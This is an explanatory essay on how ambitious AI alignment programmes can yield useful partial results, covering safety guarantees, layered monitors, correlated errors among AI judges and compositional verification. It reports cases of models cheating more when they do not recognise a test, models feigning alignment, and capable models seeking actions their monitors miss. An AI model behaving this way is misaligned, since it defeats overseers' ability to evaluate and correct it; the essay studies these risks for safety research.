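# Designing ambitious AI alignment programmes so that partial success is useful

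## What is an alignment moonshot, and what counts as partial success?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and developers change the weights until the network's outputs score well. The trained model can act towards goals, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, points out that it is hard to understand or control what such a system is "trying" to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider safety problem as ensuring that AI systems reliably avoid harmful actions, even when the systems are more intelligent than people.

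Observing a model's behaviour can reveal faults for developers to fix, but it cannot show that no faults remain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists several ways to do this: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Any conclusion from tests also depends on the test situations resembling those the model will meet later.

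That assumption is less safe for capable models, because they can often tell a test from real use. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0 per cent of cases on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. A quick experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) suggests the same of a newer model. In one task that invited cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt included a line describing the task as part of a benchmark.

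Safety tests can also understate how safely a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A test score therefore depends partly on how the model interprets the test's purpose.

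Even if every test were realistic, people would still have to be able to judge the behaviour they see. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that monitoring may stop working once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Training against bad behaviour may also produce a model that merely tries harder to avoid the penalty. Christiano guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

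Other researchers are less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 news article, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies looked sufficient, and that David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman.

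### Four moonshots

An alignment moonshot is a research programme that aims to solve a core alignment problem completely or nearly so, and is more likely than not to fail. Its full goal is the result its proponents say would solve the problem. For example, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The case for trying anyway is that success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

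Guaranteed safe AI aims at systems that come with a proof of safety, or with a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee depends on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The full goal is a system with all three, including a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

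The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began its programme with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows, even when its overseers could not tell a false report from a true one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner sees only a camera picture, which would look the same if a thief had tampered with the camera. An AI that correctly predicts the faked picture must have taken the tampering into account, and the full goal of ELK is a training method that makes the AI report the tampering, whatever its internal workings. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of why a network behaves as it does, based on its weights and internal computation, not only its observed outputs. The full goal is to find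 such explanations automatically for models trained on real-world data and use them to predict behaviour too rare to appear in samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account published by ARC, adds a last step, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train it until the estimate is acceptably small.

Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside a trained network. Its most ambitious branch aims to reverse-engineer the network completely, so that researchers could use its weights to explain everything it does and how. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes the aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as "to fully understand how neural networks work". Gao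 concedes that this might be impossible and that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding.

Whole-brain emulation is a route to advanced AI whose full goal is a software simulation of an entire human brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that this might be safer than other routes because people have long experience of humans and could reason about an emulation as they reason about each other. Nobody yet knows how much detail a faithful copy needs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) treats the role of specific proteins, and of brain cells other than neurons, as an open question.

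### Three things called partial success

A partial result is something a programme finishes on the way to its full goal, whether or not it ever gets there. People call quite different kinds of results "partial success", and the kind of result affects how it can be used.

One kind of partial success is a solution that covers the entire problem but gives less assurance. For example, when a system can't be proved safe directly, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proof that its probability of failure is below some limit, or that it will approach safe behaviour as it receives more data or computing power. They also rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5, where a simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1 and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3.

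They give a small calculation that shows how a guarantee can weaken by degrees. Suppose that a proof establishes that a system is safe for *n* steps according to a world model, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then be safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in a thousand, the formula gives about 90 per cent over 100 steps and about 37 per cent over 1,000. So an imperfect world model still gives some guarantee, though it can become much weaker over a long task. This is an example of graceful degradation, in which a programme or system loses value gradually as it falls short of its goal.

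Another kind of partial success is a finished part, which does one piece of the job completely and leaves the others undone. In guaranteed safe AI, this would be a component guarantee, a proof or certified bound about one part of a system under stated assumptions about the rest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can cover just some of a system's modules, which reduces how much people must actively control. In interpretability, Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, proposes a similar approach in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He suggests understanding tiny portions of a network rigorously and growing outwards from there.

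Solving parts of a problem does not always count as partial success, however. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* distinguishes problems that require solving every subproblem from problems that solving any one subproblem would settle. When every subproblem must be solved, solving nine out of ten may bring the main problem no closer to a solution. A system can also be harmful even if each of its parts is harmless. No single neuron can deceive anybody, as *A Mike's-Eye View* observes, but checking a network neuron by neuron would not rule out deception, because deception would arise from how the neurons interact.

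The remaining kind is a solution that does the whole job, but only under certain conditions. Researchers often begin in a restricted setting where they can check a method, for example because they already know the right answer. For ELK, Christiano and colleagues consider training a model on questions about a vault operated by a weak AI, where people can follow everything that happens. Honest answers there would be a real result, but it might not extend any further. In these easy cases, a model that reports what a human viewer would believe gives the same answers as a model that reports the truth. Their answers differ only when a plan is clever enough to fool the viewer.

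Restrictions can also lapse without anyone noticing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record supports an estimate of future safety only on similar roads and among similar drivers, and human drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

A single result can be of more than one kind. A guarantee that covers one component, and only for a limited range of inputs, is both a finished part and a restricted solution, and anyone who relies on it has to keep track of both limitations.

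Accidental byproducts are a separate matter. A project to scan brains might lead to a better microscope, and a project to verify AI systems might lead to a faster program for checking proofs. These could be valuable, perhaps more so than anything the project planned. If the director foresees such a byproduct and arranges the work to get it early, it is no longer accidental. One commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected to planning research around its expected uses, because nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. That is a fair argument for funding curiosity-driven research, but it doesn't help a research director choose between two versions of the same programme. The director can still decide beforehand which component to prove safe first, or which restricted setting to start with.

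### Three tests of standalone safety value

The standalone safety value of a partial result is how much it reduces risk if nobody ever builds on it. A result has such value if somebody can use it now, it works without the missing parts, and its limits can be stated and checked.

Suppose a company sets out to build a lift that can never hurt anyone. The lift needs ropes that never break, doors that never open onto an empty shaft, and control software without errors. The company runs out of money after finishing only a brake, which clamps the cabin to its guide rails whenever it descends faster than a set speed.

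The brake has users straight away, because owners of existing lifts can install it. A partial result in alignment also needs someone who can use it, such as a developer deciding whether to release a model or an auditor examining a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A proxy task is a measurable task chosen because success on it should indicate progress towards a goal that cannot be measured directly. A high score on a proxy task may be good evidence that a programme is on course, but by itself it does not give the developer or the auditor anything they can use.

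The limits of a lift's safety brake are easy to state and to check. The brake holds up to a certain load and speed, and it does nothing about the doors. An inspector can fill the cabin with weights, let it run too fast and see whether it stops. In alignment, a limit is often much easier to state than to check. Researchers might say that a method for reading a model's knowledge works as long as the model is not trying to defeat it, but they would need another way of seeing into the model to know whether that condition holds.

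Finally, the brake works with ordinary ropes and imperfect software. If the company had instead finished a flawless control program but never built the sensors it relies on, the program would be useless. ARC's plan has a similar dependency. To train a model against an estimate of how often it will behave unacceptably, somebody must first define acceptable behaviour mathematically, and *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC has recently spent very little time on that. A finished estimator would therefore not be enough to carry out the plan, though it might pass the test in a narrower use where a definition already exists.

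A result can pass all three tests and still be worth little if it addresses only a small part of the risk. For example, if most lift injuries come from the doors, a perfect brake won't prevent most injuries.

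## When is part of a solution worth anything on its own?

The value of a partial result depends on how risk falls as the work proceeds. If two programmes both stop with 60 per cent of the work done, one may have removed 60 per cent of the risk and the other none.

### Proportional and threshold payoffs

In the simplest case, the value of a partial solution is proportional to how much of the work is done. Suppose a company owns 1,000 equally dangerous lifts and fits them with safety brakes one at a time. After 300 lifts it has removed 30 per cent of the risk that brakes can remove, and those 300 brakes work whether or not the company fits the rest. Some alignment work is similar, such as repairing separate faults in a model that each cause about the same number of accidents. Every repair makes the model a little safer.

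A threshold payoff is zero until the work reaches a certain point, then jumps to its full value. For example, a bridge that spans nine-tenths of a river carries no traffic. The clearest case in alignment is a proof, which guarantees nothing while any step is missing, although the finished steps may have other uses.

Often nobody knows where the threshold lies, and this changes the calculation. Let *V* be the value of passing the threshold, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a programme has passed it once a share *x* of the work is complete. The expected value of getting that far is

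$$V \times F(x).$$

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, then *F*(*x*) = *x*, and the expected payoff is proportional to *x* even though the actual payoff will be all or nothing. If the threshold probably lies near the middle, the expected payoff is S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. So a researcher can believe that alignment is all or nothing and still have reason to value each step, unless they are sure the threshold lies at the very end.

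### The logistic success curve

An S-shape can also arise because effort changes the *odds* of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, makes this argument in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue. One speaker, Amber, has invested in a trading-drone company whose head has barely considered that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money. Amber hopes that good advice would raise the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 per cent. Coral, a security expert, answers that advice might make success five times as likely, moving the odds against it from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, so the chance would still round to 0.0 per cent.

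If *p* is the chance of success, multiplying the odds by *k* gives a new chance of

$$p' = \frac{kp}{1-p+kp}.$$

With *k* = 5, a chance of one in a million becomes five in a million, 15 per cent becomes 47 per cent, and 95 per cent becomes 99 per cent. The same work therefore adds about 32 percentage points to a 15 per cent chance and almost nothing to a one-in-a-million chance. Yudkowsky accepts this, and his character Coral says that a project with a 15 per cent chance would be worth trying to improve.

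Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts the curve but disputes where the world is on it. In his 2023 essay *Success without dignity*, he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and discovers nothing surprising. At that point on the curve, every improvement helps. He suggests several imperfect measures, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and attacking models heavily during training to expose bad behaviour. He concedes that it is easy to name ways each could fail, but compares them to a bednet full of holes, whose owner may still avoid malaria.

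Part of this case is out of date. Karnofsky counted it as a favourable sign that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and guessed that this would get worse. Developers now use far more of it. Karnofsky also argued that "luck could be enough" should be the strong default assumption. One reader of the essay accepted it as the default but not as a strong one, because inventors have rarely foreseen the long-term effects of powerful technologies. These objections lower the estimate, but they don't show that it belongs at the bottom of the curve.

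There is no agreed way to settle the matter. *How hard a problem is alignment?* discusses Chris Olah's diagram of five levels of difficulty, including one comparable to the Apollo programme and one at which alignment is impossible. The essay treats the choice among these levels as a main reason experts disagree so widely about the risk.

A research director can still plan under this uncertainty. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is equally likely to be one in a million or 15 per cent. A result that multiplies the odds by five then raises that chance by about 16 percentage points on average, and almost all of the gain comes from the 15 per cent case. So it makes sense to judge a partial result mainly by how much it would help if a good outcome is already a realistic possibility.

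### When every part is necessary

Some systems work only if all their parts do. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model of such systems and named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and a malfunction in one kind was enough. In the model, a firm makes a product by completing *n* tasks, and the quality *q* of each task is the share of the product's maximum value that survives it on average. Expected output is

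$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB,$$

where *k* is the firm's capital, α is a number that fixes how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. For a research programme, the important part is the product in brackets. If each *q* is the chance that one necessary part works, and the parts fail independently, multiplying them gives the chance that the whole works.

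If a solution needs five parts and each independently has a 0.8 chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Perfecting one part raises it to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Perfecting the other four one at a time raises it to 0.51, 0.64, 0.80 and 1. The first perfected part adds 8 percentage points and the last adds 20, so most of the benefit comes late, after a programme that runs short of money or time has stopped.

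Improving one part also helps more when the other parts are better. If the other four parts are at 0.5, raising the fifth from 0.8 to 1 adds about 1 percentage point. If they are at 0.95, the same improvement adds 16. This is why the best workers end up in the same firms in Kremer's model, since a firm gains most from a careful worker when its other workers are careful too. Firms in the model also can't make up for poor quality with quantity, for example by hiring two mediocre chefs in place of one good one.

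A part that nobody has built has a *q* of zero, which makes the whole product zero however good the rest is. But the programme may be able to use a crude stand-in. Four perfect parts and a stand-in that works half the time give a system that works half the time. If a programme perfects each part before starting the next, it has no working system until the end. It can avoid this by getting rough versions of all five parts running early and then replacing them one by one, so that it has a partly working system whenever it stops. This is one way to design for graceful degradation, though it helps only where a system that works half the time is of any use.

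Under Kremer's definition of quality, a *q* of 0.95 can describe a worker who always reduces the product's value by 5 per cent, or one who makes it worthless 5 per cent of the time. Kremer's firms are indifferent between the two because they care only about the average. When total failure would be an irreversible catastrophe, people may reasonably prefer a part that always loses a little value to one that occasionally fails completely.

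### When protections come in layers

Safety measures can also back each other up, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose five independent checks each miss half of a model's dangerous actions. Together they miss 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the first few checks. The first stops 50 per cent of dangerous actions, the second a further 25 per cent, and the fifth only about 3 per cent. A programme that ended after completing one check would therefore still stop half of the dangerous actions.

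If all five checks miss the same actions, however, together they still miss half, just as one check does. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures coincide perfectly.

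Real cases will usually lie in between, and a small shared weakness can account for most of the misses. Suppose none of the checks can detect one dangerous action in ten, and each check still misses half of all dangerous actions overall. Each must then miss 44 per cent of the rest. Together the five checks miss about 12 per cent, nearly four times as many as if they were independent, and adding more checks of the same sort would never bring the figure below 10 per cent.

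Whether a partial result deserves support depends on whether it catches failures that existing safety measures miss. If an existing measure misses 10 per cent of failures, a second measure that misses the same 10 per cent adds nothing. A much weaker measure that misses half of failures at random would cut the total missed to 5 per cent. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances from other techniques, even if they fail more often.

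They also compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that are easiest to adopt share nearly all their weaknesses. These techniques include training on human ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learns early to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. By their account, a better combination is debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Together, these two techniques avoid most of the seven weaknesses, but both could fail if a model generalises from its training in a dangerous way. The comparison rests on the two researchers' reasoning, which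 they call highly exploratory, and not on measured failures.

There are measurements for a narrower case, the use of several language models to judge the same material. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using the formula

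$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}},$$

where *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. By the same formula, even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel as a whole was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent.

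Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main set of items.

Correlations between pairs of checks can also fail to reveal the failures that matter most, which are those that every check misses. Suppose three checks each miss half of all failures, with no correlation between any two of them. The share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero (if every failure escapes either exactly two checks or none) to a quarter (if every failure escapes either exactly one or all three). It would be an eighth if the three checks were fully independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, pairwise correlations do not determine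 how often everything fails at once. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2 per cent. Because 17 is a small number of problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging several judges reduces errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that they all share.

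The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' mistakes coincide more when the models are individually accurate, and also when they share a developer or a basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this trend. Both studies concern ordinary questions, not attempts to detect sabotage, but they are a reason to doubt that five AI monitors protect as well as five independent layers, especially if one company trained them all.

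### What a partial result has to be worth

Designing for partial success usually involves a trade-off. Staff who are making an early result usable are not working on the full goal, and a research question that yields early results may not be the one most likely to lead to a complete solution. The following example quantifies this trade-off. Its numbers are illustrative, although 10 per cent is also the chance that Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals.

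Design A puts everything into the full goal. It has a 10 per cent chance of a success worth 100, and otherwise produces nothing. Design B gives up some of that chance and has only a 7 per cent chance of full success. If it misses, it has a 60 per cent chance of a partial result worth *v*. The expected values are

$$E_A = 0.10 \times 100 = 10$$

$$E_B = 0.07 \times 100 + 0.93 \times 0.60 \times v = 7 + 0.558v.$$

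The designs break even when 0.558*v* = 3, or *v* ≈ 5.4. Design B is better if its partial result is worth more than about one-nineteenth of the full solution. For instance, if the full solution would remove all the risk that existing safety measures leave, the partial result would have to remove more than about one-nineteenth of that risk.

In general, let *V* be the value of full success, *a* and *b* the chances of full success under designs A and B, and *r* the chance of a partial result if design B misses. The break-even value is

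$$v^{*} = \frac{(a-b)V}{(1-b)r}.$$

| Change to the example | Break-even *v* |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.4 |
| Full success is worth 200 | 10.8 |
| Design B keeps a 9% chance of full success | 1.8 |
| Design B keeps only a 5% chance | 8.8 |
| The chance of a partial result is 30% | 10.8 |
| The chance of a partial result is 90% | 3.6 |
| The chances of full success are 1% and 0.7% | 0.5 |

The break-even value depends most on how much of the chance of full success design B gives up. If the early results come from work that the full goal requires anyway, *b* is nearly equal to *a*, and almost any useful partial result justifies the design. Designing for partial success also sacrifices less in a programme that is very unlikely to succeed, as the last row of the table shows. Design B gives up 30 per cent of its chance of full success in both that row and the original example, but the absolute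 loss is smaller in that row because the chance was very small to begin with.

The example understates the value of design A, because ambitious programmes sometimes leave useful results by accident. If design A has a 20 per cent chance of leaving a result also worth *v* when it misses, the break-even value rises to 7.9. Partial results can also do harm, in which case *v* is negative and design B is worse than design A in both full success and partial results.

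Whether a real partial result would be worth 5.4 depends largely on how the benefit grows as the work progresses. The next table shows the share of the total benefit that a hypothetical programme of five equal pieces of work would have delivered after each of the first four. In the S-shaped row, the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and each piece multiplies the odds by five. In the row for necessary parts, all five parts start as rough versions at 0.8 and are perfected one at a time. The last row assumes independent checks that each miss half of failures.

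| Payoff | One piece | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Threshold at the end | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| S-shaped | 4% | 20% | 57% | 89% |
| Necessary parts, with stand-ins | 12% | 27% | 46% | 70% |
| Independent layers | 52% | 77% | 90% | 97% |

If full success is worth 100, one finished layer is worth nearly ten times the break-even value, while the first piece of the S-shaped programme is worth slightly less than break-even. Necessary parts that have no substitutes behave like the threshold row. The case for design B is therefore strong in much of the table, but it disappears if the finished pieces cannot work without the missing ones.

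### What decides the shape

Part of a solution is useful on its own if it can substitute for the other parts, but not if it needs them to work. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on economic development, describes both cases. When the inputs to production complement each other, a problem at any point can cut output substantially. When people can easily substitute one product for another, the most productive firms matter disproportionately. Both can be true of alignment research at once. The components of a guaranteed safe AI depend on one another, since a verifier needs a world model to verify against. But whole research programmes can partly substitute for one another, so it may be enough for the best of them to succeed.

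The effect of correlated failures depends on the same distinction. Correlation weakens layers that back each other up, because a situation that defeats one is likely to defeat the rest. But it helps a system whose parts must all work. If five such parts each work 80 per cent of the time, the system works 80 per cent of the time if they always fail together, but only 33 per cent if they fail independently. A programme should therefore look for diversity among measures that back each other up, but it gains nothing from diverse failures among parts that must all work.

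All these calculations change when someone is looking for the weakest part. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box contained a card the buyer could mail to have some delivered. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone a customer named.

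Suppose a system has five weaknesses and accidents are spread evenly among them. Repairing four removes 80 per cent of the accidents, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can find and use the fifth. Against that attacker, the repairs are worth nothing until all five are done. This is why Yudkowsky's security expert insists on building every part that an attacker can reach robustly, along with everything those parts interact with. The expert also advises attempting less. The secure operating system OpenBSD does far less than Ubuntu because its developers could not review so much code with the same care. For an alignment programme, the equivalent is to solve a smaller problem completely instead of leaving gaps in a larger one.

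The adversary could also be a capable model with harmful aims that searches for actions its monitors miss. Training a model to satisfy a set of judges can create a similar problem by favouring behaviour that fools them all.

Layers can still work against an adversary if a failed attempt has consequences. If five independent checks each miss half of all attacks, about 3 per cent of attacks get past all five. An attacker who can try 100 times without penalty has a 96 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the first detected attempt leads to a shutdown, the chance stays at about 3 per cent. A monitoring method may therefore be worth much more to a developer who will act on its first warning than to one who will simply restart the model.

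The size of the possible loss matters too. One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue, who had worked in fraud prevention, pointed out that banks tolerate many security holes because fraud costs them only a small fraction of their budgets and they can reimburse their customers. For such a bank, closing half the holes might save roughly half the money, even with criminals looking for the rest. This reasoning does not apply to a system where a single successful attack could cause irreversible harm.

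## How can a safety guarantee cover some components of a system and not others?

A safety guarantee that covers only some components relies on assumptions about the rest of the system, so its value depends on whether those assumptions hold and whether anyone can check them. Of the four moonshots, guaranteed safe AI has the most explicit account of what such a guarantee requires.

### Levels of strength

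Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Each component has its own scale, so a level 3 world model is not equivalent in strength to a level 3 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
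| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | Test templates with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify physics soundly | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
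| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that humans have all audited | The same search, using internal states as well |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same coverage, starting where failures are most likely |
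| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 7 verifier would cover every input if it ran for ever, but a developer who stops it after a month cannot tell how much it has missed.

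A middling level has different consequences for the specification, the world model and the verifier. A middling specification covers less. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would reject everything on its list, no matter who placed the order, but it would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. A middling world model makes the guarantee less trustworthy, because a proof that a controller is safe in a learned simulator is only as reliable as the simulator. A middling verifier provides only test results, with no guarantee. A programme that may run out of time but is meant to produce a guarantee should therefore prove something narrow, even if it could test something much broader.

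Developers can also use rigorous models of a system's sensors and looser models of the people around it. A world model can list a range of things a person might do without predicting which they will do, and the verifier can then check that the system is safe in every case.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect some narrow guarantees to be feasible and useful even if the most ambitious proposals are not. Besides the DNA synthesisers, their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that provably stops working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

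### When two guarantees depend on each other

A component is rarely safe whatever happens around it. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, which holds as long as the assumption does. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, write this as two conditions. Let *s* be the component's internal state and *i* its input. The component then moves to a new state *u*(*s*, *i*), and its output *v*(*s*) depends only on its current state. Write φ for "this state is safe", α for "this input meets the assumption" and γ for "this output meets the guarantee". Somebody has to prove that

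$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i))$$

$$\varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

The first line means that a safe state and an acceptable input always lead to another safe state. The second means that a safe state always produces an acceptable output.

To combine several components, an engineer checks that their guarantees, together with any assumptions about the outside world, imply every component's assumption. The engineer also checks that the components' guarantees imply the guarantee for the whole system. If both checks succeed, the whole system is safe, and nobody has to re-examine the inside of any component.

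Two components' safety guarantees can sometimes depend on each other without the argument being circular. Suppose a robot arm moves slowly as long as a camera reports its position accurately, and the camera reports accurately as long as the arm moves slowly, because fast movement blurs the picture. If the arm starts at rest and the camera starts with a sharp picture, both starting states are safe, so the arm's first movement is slow and the camera's first report is accurate. Each component therefore receives an acceptable input, moves to another safe state and produces another acceptable output. This can repeat indefinitely, since each step relies only on the step before.

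Safety depends on the starting state. If the arm is already moving fast when the system starts, the camera's picture is blurred and its reports are wrong, so nothing makes the arm slow down. Both guarantees remain true, because neither covers what happens when its assumption fails, but the arm is dangerous.

Circular reasoning also fails for promises that something will eventually happen. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) describes two processes that each hold a number and repeatedly copy the other's. Each number will eventually be 1 if the other one is, but if both start at 0, they stay at 0 because each process only copies the other's 0.

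Two processes can each promise that something will always hold, relying on the other's promise, because such a promise can be broken only at a definite moment. One process would have to break its promise first, while the other was still keeping its own, and the first process's guarantee rules that out. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* therefore requires each guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. In an AI system, "the agent never leaves its sandbox" can safely form part of such a loop, but "the agent eventually reports its mistakes" cannot, because there is no definite moment at which a promise about "eventually" is broken.

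Many real guarantees are also matters of degree. Capucci and Myers extend their rule to systems that change continuously, where the guarantee is that a system settles down again after a disturbance. When such systems feed into one another they need "enough slack", which roughly means that each must settle strongly enough to absorb the disturbances it receives from the others. For example, suppose two components feed into each other, and one passes on 50 per cent of any error it receives while the other passes on 80 per cent. An error shrinks to 40 per cent of its size each time it goes round the loop, and to about 1 per cent after five trips. If both components pass on 110 per cent, the error grows to 2.6 times its original size after five trips.

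Assume-guarantee reasoning lets a programme finish components separately and reuse them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a library of verified modules for AI agents, such as a routine that always records a payment instruction before issuing it. The same routine could serve agents with different budgets and goals. But its guarantee holds only under the conditions in which it was verified, and combining modules may require additional arguments.

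Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations of their method to future work. Neural networks pose a further difficulty because many have no formal specification. For example, nobody has a precise definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it can be easier to specify what the whole car must avoid. Some researchers then use software to work backwards from such a specification to what each component would have to guarantee.

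### A certified bound on a neural network

Mathematicians can already prove some things about a neural network itself. The best-developed example concerns image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool with changes too small for a person to see. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to turn any classifier into one with certified resistance to such changes. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

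Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability of the most common answer and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01,

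$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16.$$

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter each of 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

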